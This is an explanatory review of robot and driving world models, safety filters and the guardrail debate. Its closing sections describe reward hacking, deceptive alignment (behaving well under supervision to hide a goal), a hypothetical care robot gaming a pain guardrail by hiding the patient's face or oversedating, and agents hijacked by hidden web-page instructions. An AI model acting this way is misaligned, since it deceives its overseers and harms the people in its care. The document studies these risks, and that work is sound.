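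One task in the World-VLA-Loop experiments was to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of training, the policy had learned to move the gripper in front of the cube, which doesn't push it toward the dustpan. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the world model's inaccurate predictions of what that movement would do. They then recorded the new policy's attempts on the real robot, added them to the world model's training data, and trained the policy again from its original starting point. The second policy pushed the cube more precisely.

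### Training a robot inside a world model

Despite this problem, the training in World-VLA-Loop improved performance on a real robot arm. The policy was a VLA model that had learned from about 50 successful demonstrations of each task. The world model generated the video the policy would see after each action and predicted whether the attempt had succeeded, which provided the reward. The table shows success rates on the physical robot.

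| Task | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

Each success rate comes from 30 physical attempts, so the cube's improvement after one round, from 8 successes to 12, could easily be chance. The cup's improvement over two rounds, from 4 to 15, almost certainly isn't. The final policies still failed about half the time.

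Results were closer to ideal when the "real" environment was itself a simulator. On six tasks in LIBERO, a simulated set of robot tasks, training in the world model raised average success from 83% to 96%. Training directly in LIBERO produced averages between 98% and 99% over the task groups that included these six. Training in a learned copy therefore lost little on these tasks. However, LIBERO is a tidier environment than a laboratory, and the policy's starting success rate was much higher in LIBERO.

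Training on failures was essential to the world model's accuracy. Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so they contain many examples of a gripper closing on a cup and few of one closing just beside it. Liu and colleagues added attempts that had narrowly failed. They then gave the world model the recorded actions from real attempts and checked whether the generated video ended in the same outcome. It did in 90% of cases for the cup and 84% for the cube. Without the narrow failures in training, the share on real-world tasks was 54%, only slightly above chance if about half the attempts failed.

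In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) found weaker results when they used world models to generate demonstrations rather than as practice environments. For each of six world models, they trained a VLA policy on 25 trajectories the model generated. On a bottle-adjusting task, these policies succeeded 1% to 45% of the time, compared with 77% for a policy trained on real data from the benchmark. On a bell-pressing task, they succeeded 21% to 71% of the time, and two of them beat the 66% achieved by the policy trained on real data. Shang and colleagues ran all these tests in the physics simulator RoboTwin, so even the "real" data came from a simulation.

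They also combined 16 measures of video quality into a single score. The score correlated well with human ratings of the videos (0.83), but only weakly with how often a robot succeeded when it took its actions from the world model (0.36). The second figure is imprecise because it comes from a small number of models. Still, it fits a warning in *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) that a realistic predicted future is of limited use to a robot if it doesn't follow from the robot's actions.

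### Ranking robot policies

Testing a finished policy in a world model should be less vulnerable to exploitation than training one there, because a fixed policy isn't searching for errors. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, built a world model for this purpose. A test works as follows:

1. The policy receives a real opening image from each camera, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction.
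2. It outputs a short sequence of actions.
3. ProWorld predicts what each camera would show next and where the joints would be.
4. The policy receives these predictions as if they were real and acts again. The local tasks take about 25 such rounds.
5. A vision-language model watches the generated video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

Wang and colleagues tested three policies on four tasks, which gives 12 policy-task pairs, and compared the success rates predicted by a world model with those of a real robot. The correlation was 0.95. It was 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World, two other world models.

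This is a strong result, but 12 pairs are not many. If we treat them as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.83 to 0.99 for ProWorld's correlation and about 0.16 to 0.90 for Cosmos 3 Nano's. A high correlation also doesn't show that a world model can identify the best policy for a particular task, which is what an engineer choosing a policy needs. If some tasks are much harder than others, a world model could achieve a high correlation by separating hard tasks from easy ones, even if it couldn't identify the best of the three policies for any task.

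Before the test, Wang and colleagues had also trained ProWorld further on recordings of the same robot and tasks. The result supports using a world model to compare policies in a familiar setting, but it is weaker evidence that this would work with a new robot or kitchen.

In WorldArena, Shang and colleagues tested five versions of one policy, each trained on a different amount of data, and found that Ctrl-World's predictions correlated strongly with success in RoboTwin. In the ProWorld study, Ctrl-World's correlation was only 0.33. The five versions in WorldArena probably differed a lot in skill, which makes them easier to rank, and Ctrl-World had trained on data from RoboTwin. So one can't assume that a world model's correlation on one set of policies and tasks will hold for others.

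The largest of these comparisons with real robots is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after each movement, then compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. They report that the simulator accurately ranked eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and that predicted success correlated strongly with real success.

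They then changed the scenes in ways the policies had not been trained for. They used an image editor to alter the opening picture, for example by adding a toy or replacing the object the robot had to pick up, and rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would affect success least, a coloured cloth on the table more, and an unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86, though it is based on only a handful of points. The videos also showed why the policy failed with new objects. In one case, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana, a more familiar object.

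The simulator was less useful for comparing policies on unfamiliar objects, because all the policies did badly with them, so their results differed little.

### Right order, wrong rates

A world model can rank policies perfectly and still be badly wrong about how often each one fails. Suppose three policies really fail 1%, 2% and 4% of the time, and a world model predicts 11%, 12% and 14%. The order is right and the correlation is 1.0, because adding the same amount to every rate doesn't change it. But the predicted failure rate of the best policy is 11 times the real one. If a warehouse accepts at most 3% failures, engineers relying on these predictions would reject all three policies, even though two are good enough.

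Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to their 12 pairs of real and predicted success rates, which shows how far ProWorld's predictions were off. They did this for two versions of the model, one of which had also trained on failed grasps from a simulator. The line is $y = 0.76x + 18.41$ for the version trained without the failures and $y = 0.82x + 10.53$ for the version trained with them, where $x$ is the real success rate in per cent and $y$ is the predicted one.

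| Real success | Predicted, without failure data | Predicted, with failure data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 34% | 27% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 80% | 79% | 76% |
| 100% | 94% | 93% |

Both versions overrate weak policies and slightly underrate strong ones. Wang and colleagues trace the overrating to what they call interaction hallucinations. For example, the gripper may miss a banana, but the generated video shows the banana rising with it. To give the model examples of misses, they replayed successful grasps in a physics simulator with the hand slightly out of place and kept the runs in which the object stayed down. This raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95, but it cut the overrating from 14 points to 7 for a policy that succeeds 20% of the time in the real world.

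Some of the remaining error may come from noise in the real trials. The 12 pairs share 200 real attempts, or about 17 each, so a measured success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 12 points. This noise makes the fitted line flatter than it should be. A pair that had bad luck on the real robot is plotted too far to the left, so the model's estimate for it looks too high.

The direction of the error varies between studies. Shang and colleagues tested two world models as policy evaluators and found that both overestimated success. They suspect that the models had learned too much from successful examples. The Veo simulator underestimated success rates, probably because it has trouble with contact, particularly with small objects. In one generated video, a new object appears while the gripper is handling another, and faults like this can spoil a simulated attempt that would have worked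 in reality.

Engineers therefore can't apply a standard correction. They could run some real trials, fit a line like the one for ProWorld and use it to adjust later predictions. But the adjustment would be reliable only for similar policies and tasks, and engineers would have to redo it whenever the world model changed.

Choosing a policy by its simulated score also brings back the selection problem. If eight policies are equally good and their predicted scores have independent normal errors, the winner's score will be too high by about 1.4 standard deviations on average. The winner therefore needs a fresh test on the real robot, and its simulated score shouldn't be used to estimate how it will perform.

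### Looking for unsafe behaviour

Some uses of a world model don't require accurate rates. Choromanski and colleagues also used the Veo simulator for red teaming, or searching for situations where a system misbehaves. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped select scenes where the danger depended on both the picture and the instruction, such as a request for "the bottle" when one of several bottles was unsafe to pick up. The researchers then ran their strongest policy in these scenes and watched what it did.

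In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" In the generated video, the gripper moved to the block and touched the hand. In another, the robot had to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, and it closed the lid without moving them. When the researchers set up both scenes with real props, the robot did the same things.

These tests found real faults without first putting anyone's hand in danger. It doesn't matter much for this purpose if the simulator is sometimes wrong, because one careful check with props can rule out a false alarm, and engineers can fix any fault that proves real.

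The tests don't show how often the policy is unsafe or how many dangers the simulator misses. Choromanski and colleagues present examples, not rates, so readers can't tell how many predicted accidents failed to occur with real props. Missed dangers are even harder to count, because counting them would require real trials in scenes that the simulator had predicted to be safe. The simulator's worst errors also involve contact, as do most ways for a robot to hurt someone or break something. The episodes lasted eight seconds, which leaves out accidents that develop slowly, such as when the robot puts a cup down too near the edge and knocks it off a minute later.

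### Driving models and road data

Self-driving companies have a particularly strong reason to want a learned simulator, since they can't stage serious accidents on public roads. *The Waymo World Model* (2026) describes one that Waymo built on Genie 3, DeepMind's general-purpose world model. It simulates the car's camera footage and its lidar readings, which measure distance with laser light. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other vehicles, or replay a recorded drive with different driving, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way. Waymo expects the model to help it expand into more markets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026).

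Waymo argues for using Genie 3 on the grounds that a simulator trained only on a company's own drives is limited to what its cars have encountered. Genie 3 was trained on a huge and varied collection of videos, so it can generate a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant in the road. The argument is reasonable for how the scenes look, but Waymo published them as demonstrations, and its announcement doesn't compare simulated driving with real driving. Waymo also has no recordings of its own to compare with scenes its cars have never encountered.

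The British company Wayve has developed a series of driving world models called GAIA. The technical report *GAIA-2* (2025) presents a model that generates video from several cameras at once for roads in Britain, the United States and Germany, and covers both common and rare situations. James (2025) reported that Wayve launched the next model, GAIA-3, in December 2025 to evaluate and validate driving systems.

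According to EVMagz, Wayve's early internal tests indicate that performance in GAIA-3 matches real driving results more closely than before. Outsiders can't judge this claim without the figures, and a large gap could remain even if it is true. EVMagz also reports that Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project to find out whether models like GAIA-3 are good enough for formal safety evaluation. The need for such a project suggests that the question is still open.

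The public evidence for driving models is much thinner than for robot arms, where researchers have published real-world success rates alongside the predicted ones. Waymo could run a similar comparison. Its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by early 2026, which should include many close calls. Engineers could start the world model a few seconds before each close call, give it the car's actions, and check how often the generated drive ended the same way. They would need to use drives that the model hadn't trained on.

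### Why rare accidents are the hardest to reproduce

In the United States, a crash occurs about once every 535,000 miles, and only 0.064% of crashes involve a tree, according to figures in Autonomous Vehicle International. That is roughly one collision with a tree every 840 million miles. At these rates, 200 million miles of driving would include about 370 crashes of all kinds, but there would be only about a one-in-five chance of a crash into a tree. A company of Waymo's size has enough road data to check a simulator's overall crash rate, but not its rate for a particular rare type of crash.

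When an event is rare, there are few examples for training a model or for checking what it has learned. Engineers would need about 3,000 attempts without an accident to show with 95% confidence that a robot causes one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. That is nearly twice as many real trials as in the whole Veo study.

Even a small error rate can hide a rare event. Suppose a car crashes on 1 drive in 10,000, and the world model reproduces those crashes perfectly but also invents a crash on 1% of safe drives. In 10,000 simulated drives, engineers will see about 101 crashes, of which 100 are false. If a software update doubles the true risk, the count will rise to about 102, too small a change to notice. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for a robot arm that succeeds half the time, but here it is 100 times as large as the crash rate the engineers want to measure.

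A learned simulation can also make outcomes look safer than they would be. A model trained on thousands of cars braking in time may generate another car braking in time even when a real one would crash, just as ProWorld without its failure data showed bananas being lifted after the gripper had missed them. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 200 works on world models, explains that such errors are to be expected because the models sample from patterns in their training data, where most drives end safely, instead of solving equations of motion.

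The same review found that only 6 of 163 systems let an engineer look up physical state, such as an object's exact position, while the simulation is running. With the others, someone has to judge from the generated images whether two cars touched. An error of a few centimetres can lead them to record a near miss as a crash, or the reverse.

Generating dangerous scenes on demand solves part of the problem. An engineer can test a car on a thousand simulated flooded streets. But the risk from flooding depends on both how often the car meets a flooded street and how often it crashes on one, and the simulation can supply only the second figure. Suppose a car meets a flooded street every 10 million miles and crashes on 20% of them in the simulator. The estimated risk is then one such crash per 50 million miles. If the simulated tyres grip too well and the true crash rate is 60%, the real risk is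 three times as high. Grip is hard to judge from video, and the video generators in What-If World did worse on friction than on any other kind of change.

Researchers improved world models for robot arms by collecting failures on purpose. Missing a cup does no harm, so Liu and colleagues could record about 50 failures for each task. Car makers can stage some collisions with dummies on a test track, but they can't let cars hit real pedestrians to collect training data for a world model.

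## Can agents use a world model to foresee harm and avoid it?

Agents can use a world model to avoid a harm if their designers have defined that harm and the model has learned to predict it. In experiments so far, such agents had fewer collisions, spilled less and broke fewer rules, often without doing worse at their tasks. There is little evidence that they avoid harms nobody has defined, and researchers disagree about whether better foresight would make a very capable agent safer.

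### Planning under a cost limit

The planner that pushed the glass subtracted a penalty for predicted falls from its score, so a big enough gain could outweigh the danger. An alternative is to set a limit on the danger and maximise reward within it:

$$\max_{\pi} J^R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C(\pi) \le b.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J^R$ its expected total reward, $J^C$ its expected total safety cost, and $b$ the limit on that cost. The world model predicts both totals from its rollouts.

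Suppose a robot has to cross a room full of vases and may touch them at most twice in total.

| Route | Predicted reward | Predicted contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 10 | 5 |
| Slight detour | 8 | 1 |
| Long detour | 6 | 0 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.3 per contact, the straight route would score 8.5 and the slight detour 7.7, so the robot would take the straight route and hit the vases. The limit rules out that route however high its reward, so the robot takes the slight detour.

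Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, built an agent of this kind on top of Dreamer. One version plans at every step. It samples many action sequences and predicts the reward and cost of each. If enough stay under the cost limit, it ranks those by reward. Otherwise, it ranks all the sequences by cost to find the least dangerous. It then samples new sequences similar to the best ones, repeats the process several times and carries out the first action. Another version trains a policy on 15-step rollouts and doesn't plan at run time.

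Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks where a robot must reach a goal without hitting anything. On five tasks with camera input, the version with a trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model agent, with 94.3% less cost, the benchmark's measure of safety violations. The reward matters because a robot can keep its cost at zero by never moving.

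One of the rival methods planned with the exact simulator instead of a learned model, but it still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its limited planning horizon, since it had no critic to estimate safety violations beyond that horizon. A rollout that ends half a second before a collision doesn't include the collision, even if every prediction in it is correct.

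How well SafeDreamer reduced safety violations also depended heavily on the size of its latent state and on training the model to reconstruct its observations, probably because the robot can avoid only hazards that its latent state represents.

The costs came from the simulator, which reported one whenever the robot hit something, so the robot learned partly by hitting things. Learning through collisions is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. *VLM-SAFE* (2025), a method for autonomous driving, learns from a fixed set of recordings that already include costs. This avoids new collisions during training, but the recordings must contain enough examples of dangerous situations to learn from.

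### Recognising a state that is already doomed

Some accidents become unavoidable before anything visible has gone wrong. If a robot arm yanks an open bag of sweets up by its closed end, the sweets will fall out even if the arm stops at once. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter that learns to recognise these situations from a world model's latent state.

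The filter relies on two learned functions. The first is the present safety margin, $\ell(z)$, which is positive if the latent state $z$ is safe and negative if a failure has already happened. To train it for the bag, Nakamura and colleagues labelled camera images by hand according to whether sweets had spilled. The second is the value,

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\},$$

where $z'$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$. The value is the lowest margin the robot will pass through if it does its best from now on. If the value is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

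Suppose the arm has just yanked the bag, with these invented numbers:

1. No sweets have come out, so the present margin is $\ell(z) = 0.4$.
2. The arm can keep lifting, stop or lower the bag. The world model predicts the state that follows each action, and the values of those states are −0.6, −0.3 and −0.1.
3. The best the arm can reach is therefore −0.1.
4. The value of the present state is $\min\{0.4, -0.1\} = -0.1$. The bag is doomed to spill although nothing has gone wrong yet.

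One step earlier, just before the yank, the margin was 0.5. The arm could either yank, which leads to the state where a spill is unavoidable, or lift slowly, which leads to a state with value 0.35. The value was therefore $\min\{0.5, 0.35\} = 0.35$, so the arm could still avoid the spill. A filter is useful at this point. It takes the action that the robot's policy proposes, predicts the next state, and looks up that state's value. If the value is above a threshold, which was 0.3 on the real arm, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the action that leads to the highest value. Here it would replace the yank with the slow lift.

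The filter has to predict only one step ahead at run time because it learned the value function beforehand, from rollouts in the world model. Computing that function exactly is infeasible for a latent state with hundreds of numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues approximated it with reinforcement learning. Their training formula mixes in some of the present margin:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\}.$$

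The discount factor $\gamma$ has to be close to 1. In the example, the formula gives $0.4 - 0.5\gamma$, so any $\gamma$ below 0.8 would give the doomed state a positive value and make it look safe.

### How well the filter worked

Nakamura and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The filter, working from images, wrongly classed a state as safe in 0.3% of cases. Its controller avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting positions where an ideal controller could, compared with 246 for a similar controller that had access to the car's true position.

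They then retrained the world model on data in which the car never turned right, and the new filter treated every state that required a right turn as unsafe. The filter was too cautious because the training data didn't include that escape route. If the data had instead left out a hazard, the filter would not be cautious enough.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would not have worked. The arm's policy was trained using Dreamer, with a reward that penalized toppling. The table also includes SQRL, a filter that used the same world model and failure classifier but blocked actions whose estimated risk exceeded a fixed limit. Each row covers 50 attempts.

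| Method | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With the latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The filter cut the number of attempts with a toppled block from 18 to 10, a difference that could partly be due to chance. The comparison with SQRL's stricter setting is clearer. With either filter, a block toppled in about a fifth of attempts, but SQRL stopped the arm from finishing most of its tasks.

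In one recorded failure, the value function gave an earlier warning than the classifier. The arm bumped the red blocks halfway through a 28-step sequence, and they fell slowly. The value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they were down.

The real-world test used a bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of people using the arm to pick up the bag without spilling, and 150 of people spilling the sweets. They then tested the filter with a policy that had learned to grab the bag by the wrong end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 only one sweet fell out. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The filter also didn't hinder a good policy, which spilled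 one sweet in 15 attempts with or without it.

The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a table with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of classic and peanut M&M's, although with the classic M&M's it started to intervene before the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, but the predictor had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. That would mean the filter could recognise a spill but couldn't correctly predict which actions would cause one.

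### When safe and unsafe situations look the same

A filter can also fail because the latent state leaves out the hazard. If an action is safe in one situation and dangerous in another, but both situations have the same latent state, the filter must treat the action the same way in both. It can then reliably block the action where it is dangerous only by also blocking it where it is safe.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) calculated how many safe actions a filter must refuse for this reason. They grouped recorded actions into cells, each containing similar actions taken in similar latent states. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous action.

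In an invented example, a robot's records contain 1,000 pushes in two cells. The first cell has 500 safe pushes and no dangerous ones. The second has 450 safe pushes and 50 dangerous ones, because the latent state doesn't show whether an obstacle is in the way. The overlap is 450 of the 950 safe pushes, or 47%. A filter that makes one decision per cell can avoid all 50 dangerous pushes only by refusing the whole second cell, including that 47% of the safe pushes. The general proof applies the same argument to any number of cells.

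To test this, Mootz and colleagues simulated a ball rolling through a maze with a block in a random place. The block was visible to the camera. They compared three designs:

- **Planner's latent state.** The world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier then learns to spot dangerous actions from the latent state that the planner uses.
- **Joint training.** The world model also learns to predict the safety labels, which changes its latent state, and the filter uses the changed state.
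- **Separate encoder.** A second encoder learns from the safety labels alone, and the filter uses its output instead of the world model's.

With joint training, the planner would normally use the changed latent state too, but Mootz and colleagues kept the planner on the original world model in all three tests. They calibrated each filter on 598 dangerous actions that the classifier had not trained on. They ranked these actions by how dangerous the classifier rated them and set the threshold at the 11th lowest rating. The filter then has at most a 2% chance of accepting a new dangerous action, if that action comes from the same distribution as the 598.

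| | Planner's latent state | Joint training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Dangerous actions accepted, all kinds | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Dangerous actions accepted, block only | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of all episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the separate encoder, these figures fell to 6% and 1%.

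Mootz and colleagues tested whether each latent state represented the block by making 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. With the planner's latent state, the filter refused the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted it in both in the other 116. A filter that can't distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones can therefore accept dangerous actions as well as refuse safe ones. This is why the filter accepted 15% of the dangerous actions involving the block, despite accepting under 2% of dangerous actions overall. The calibration controls only the average rate, and most dangerous actions in the data involved walls, whose positions the latent state did reflect.

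The planner's latent state probably left out the block because the block rarely helps predict where the ball goes next. It is more surprising that adding safety labels to the world model's training changed so little.

Missing information explains only some of the refusals. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same kind of classifier the exact positions of the ball and the block, it still refused 26% of safe actions in the records, compared with 16% with the separate encoder. So the separate encoder probably helps partly by putting the information in a form that is easier to classify. With the exact-position classifier, the ball still reached 74% of its goals, so which safe actions a filter refuses can matter more than how many it refuses.

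All these results come from one simulated maze and one world model. The 2% guarantee applies only to random actions like those in the records, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to a planner's own actions for future work.

### Foreseeing trouble on a computer

For software agents, some of the worst harms appear long after the action that caused them. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes the computer's main Python version to run a Python project. The project then works, but other programs that depend on the old version break, and the user may have to reinstall the system.

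SafePred is a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface. Its world model is a language model that receives the task, the current screen contents, recent steps and a list of safety policies. Before each action, it does the following:

1. It describes in words how the screen will change and how the action will affect the task in the long run.
2. It lists any policies that the predicted results would violate.
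3. If the resulting risk score is above a threshold, it explains the problem to the agent, which revises its plan and proposes another action.

SafePred makes a single judgment about an action's long-term effects, such as whether it creates an obstacle that the agent can't remove, instead of predicting them step by step. Chen and colleagues chose this because errors accumulate in multi-step predictions, but it also means that SafePred's "world model" works quite differently from a learned simulator that rolls out future states.

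The tests used GPT-4o as the agent on two benchmarks. OS-Harm contains desktop tasks in which the agent may make a harmful mistake or encounter malicious instructions. WASP tests whether hidden instructions in web pages can hijack an agent. HarmonyGuard is an earlier guardrail that checks actions against policies without predicting their consequences.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: complied | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: complied | WASP: completed |
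|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77% | 55% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

SafePred did best on every measure, but WASP is a weak test of foresight because the danger is already on the screen. The 44 OS-Harm tasks that Chen and colleagues classify as having long-term risks are a better test, and the benefit there is much smaller. The agent complied with the policies in 41 of these tasks without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. With a general safety prompt, it also complied in all 44 but completed only one.

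Chen and colleagues report that SafePred completed 35% of these long-term tasks, but that is the same as its overall figure for OS-Harm. Their other totals imply that it completed 11 of the 44 (25%), compared with 10 without a guardrail and 3 with HarmonyGuard. SafePred therefore prevented up to three violations on long-term risks without reducing the number of completed tasks. This is a good result for a guardrail, but the effect is too small to show that prediction was responsible.

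In a separate test on WASP, the guardrails only labeled individual actions as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%, so predicting consequences improved the labels by about one percentage point. Much of SafePred's advantage may therefore come from how it helps the agent replan. On OS-Harm, SafePred increased average token use per task from 133,000 without a guardrail to 248,000. It also increased average latency from 79 to 233 seconds, about the same as with HarmonyGuard.

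### Whose risk awareness is it?

In each of these systems, the definition of harm came from a person or a simulator. SafeDreamer got its cost signal from the simulator, and Mootz and colleagues' labels recorded whether the ball touched something. Nakamura and colleagues looked through their recordings for spilled sweets. Chen and colleagues took SafePred's policies from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so SafePred had a written description of the behaviour on which it would be judged.

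Zou (2026) notes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that safety constraints and definitions of acceptable behaviour often remain outside the world model.

But the agents did learn to recognise a danger that nobody had labelled. In the red-block experiment, the labels covered only blocks that had already fallen. The value function still identified step 14 as dangerous by working backwards through the world model's predictions. This is a form of foresight, and it means designers do not have to list every way an accident can start.

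The filter does not extend to new kinds of harm, because its value function depends on the environment only through the margin $\ell$ and the predicted states. If $\ell$ measures spills, an action that crushes the sweets inside the bag has a high value because nothing has spilled. The filter would allow that action even if the world model predicted the crushing perfectly. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that each additional constraint requires a new value function.

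A direct test would leave one kind of harm out of the labels and see whether the agent avoids it anyway. None of these experiments ran such a test. The tests with other bags came closest, but they changed the conditions and kept the harm the same.

SafePred seems the most general of these systems, because one of its policies requires every action to contribute to the user's goal, rather than covering a specific harm. In one case, the agent was about to fix a security flaw in a web application by overwriting the vulnerable code with code that would have caused syntax errors. SafePred flagged this under the general policy because it would have broken the application. In another case, it detected that the agent was repeating an action that achieved nothing.

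The general policy works for harms that interfere with the task. It is less likely to catch harms that advance the task or affect someone else. For example, an agent told to free up disk space might delete a colleague's only copy of a file, which advances the goal. SafePred might still flag the deletion, because its language model was trained on a lot of text about the value of other people's files. But it would then be relying mostly on what the model had learned about human values, not on the model's ability to predict the next screen.

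That suggests a way to cover more harms without listing them. Nakamura and colleagues think that vision-language models could take over labelling images, and such a model could label many kinds of accident besides spills. The filter would then avoid whatever the model labelled harmful. Mootz and colleagues also cite AnySafe, a 2026 filter that can adapt to a different constraint at run time, though somebody still has to choose the constraint.

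Even for labelled harms, the risk awareness belongs to the whole system more than to the world model. The policy that grabbed the Skittles bag by the wrong end never learned to avoid spills. It proposed the same bad movements with and without the filter, and the filter made the system safer by overriding them. SafeDreamer is more integrated because it uses predicted harm to choose a plan, but its designers still set the limit on how much harm it accepts.

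### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun thinks agents built this way can be controlled because their objectives are separate from their predictions. His 2022 design has a module that calculates the agent's "discomfort", and Huang and colleagues cite it as a forerunner of SafeDreamer. In lecture slides, LeCun (2023) adds guardrail objectives, which he defines as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The agent uses its world model to find a sequence of actions that does well on both the task objective and the guardrails.

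He contrasts this with systems that act without predicting the consequences. In an April 2026 lecture, he said this was a very bad way to choose an action and "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026). In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and said language models rely on fine-tuning instead.

His argument has some force. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's behaviour using examples, and nobody can be sure how the model will behave in situations the examples didn't cover. A guardrail objective applies to every plan the agent considers, including plans for new situations. Engineers can read and test it, and they can add more. If it is immutable, the agent can't unlearn it while practising its task.

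If a guardrail is only one term in a sum, the agent can trade it against the task. The Dreamer policy in the block experiment had a penalty for toppling in its reward, but it still knocked over a red block in 36% of attempts. Nakamura and colleagues had tuned the reward weights, though they concede that more tuning might have helped. LeCun (2026) describes the search for a plan as "subject to safety guardrails", which sounds more like SafeDreamer's limit on predicted harm. The agent can't trade away a strict limit, but it needs a fallback when no available plan satisfies it. SafeDreamer then picks the plan with the least predicted harm, which may still be harmful.

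### The case against relying on guardrails

The main objection is that nobody knows how to write objectives for a very capable agent. The essay *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts that LeCun's architecture might lead to controllable and even kind AI, but only if somebody solves a hard technical problem with its intrinsic cost module, which contains the agent's built-in objectives.

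Harm to a person is much harder than a collision to define in terms that a machine can calculate. Suppose a care robot has a guardrail against causing pain, which it measures from the patient's facial expression. The robot could satisfy the guardrail by being gentle, but also by turning the patient's face away from the camera or giving too much sedative. A robot with a good world model and a thorough planner is more likely to discover the harmful options than one with a poor world model, because it searches for whatever actions it predicts will score well on its objective.

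An immutable guardrail can also become unreliable as the world model keeps learning. In LeCun's design, the guardrail would most naturally take its input from the latent state, but further training changes how that state represents the world. A fixed formula that once measured the distance between the robot's gripper and a person's hand may then measure something else. Engineers could freeze the encoder, which would stop it from learning about new hazards, or retrain the guardrail, which would then no longer be immutable. A separate safety encoder like the one in the maze experiment would avoid this conflict for hazards that engineers can label in advance.

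Parmar (2026) argues in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* that foresight makes some failures worse. According to Parmar, an agent that can simulate the results of its actions is better at reward hacking (scoring well in ways its designers didn't intend) and deceptive alignment (behaving well under supervision to conceal a different goal). To deceive its supervisors, an agent has to predict how they will react, so a world model would plausibly help.

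An agent can also use foresight to pursue a harmful goal. The safety filter's equation picks the action with the highest value, and replacing the maximum with a minimum would produce a controller that steers towards spills, using the same world model and labelled images. Reversing the sign of SafeDreamer's cost would make it seek out collisions. Better predictions would make both altered systems more effective at causing damage.

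### How each side can answer, and the evidence so far

Defenders of guardrails can reply that guardrails don't require a complete definition of human welfare. A robot could have many narrow ones, such as a speed limit near people and a rule against pointing a knife at anyone. Narrow rules are easier to check, and a robot has fewer ways to satisfy them without being safe. If a rule turns out to be wrong, engineers can find and correct the faulty line, which is harder when the fault is spread across the weights of a neural network. As for misuse, any capable system will be dangerous if it is given harmful goals, whether or not it has an explicit world model.

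The critics' best answer is that narrow rules leave gaps, and a better planner will find more of them. Engineers can correct a rule only after they notice that it failed. That is tolerable if the failure is a minor one, such as a broken vase, but some failures are irreversible, and an agent that can predict its supervisors' reactions may avoid the failures they would notice. Being able to read an objective is also less useful if it refers to a latent state that nobody can interpret.

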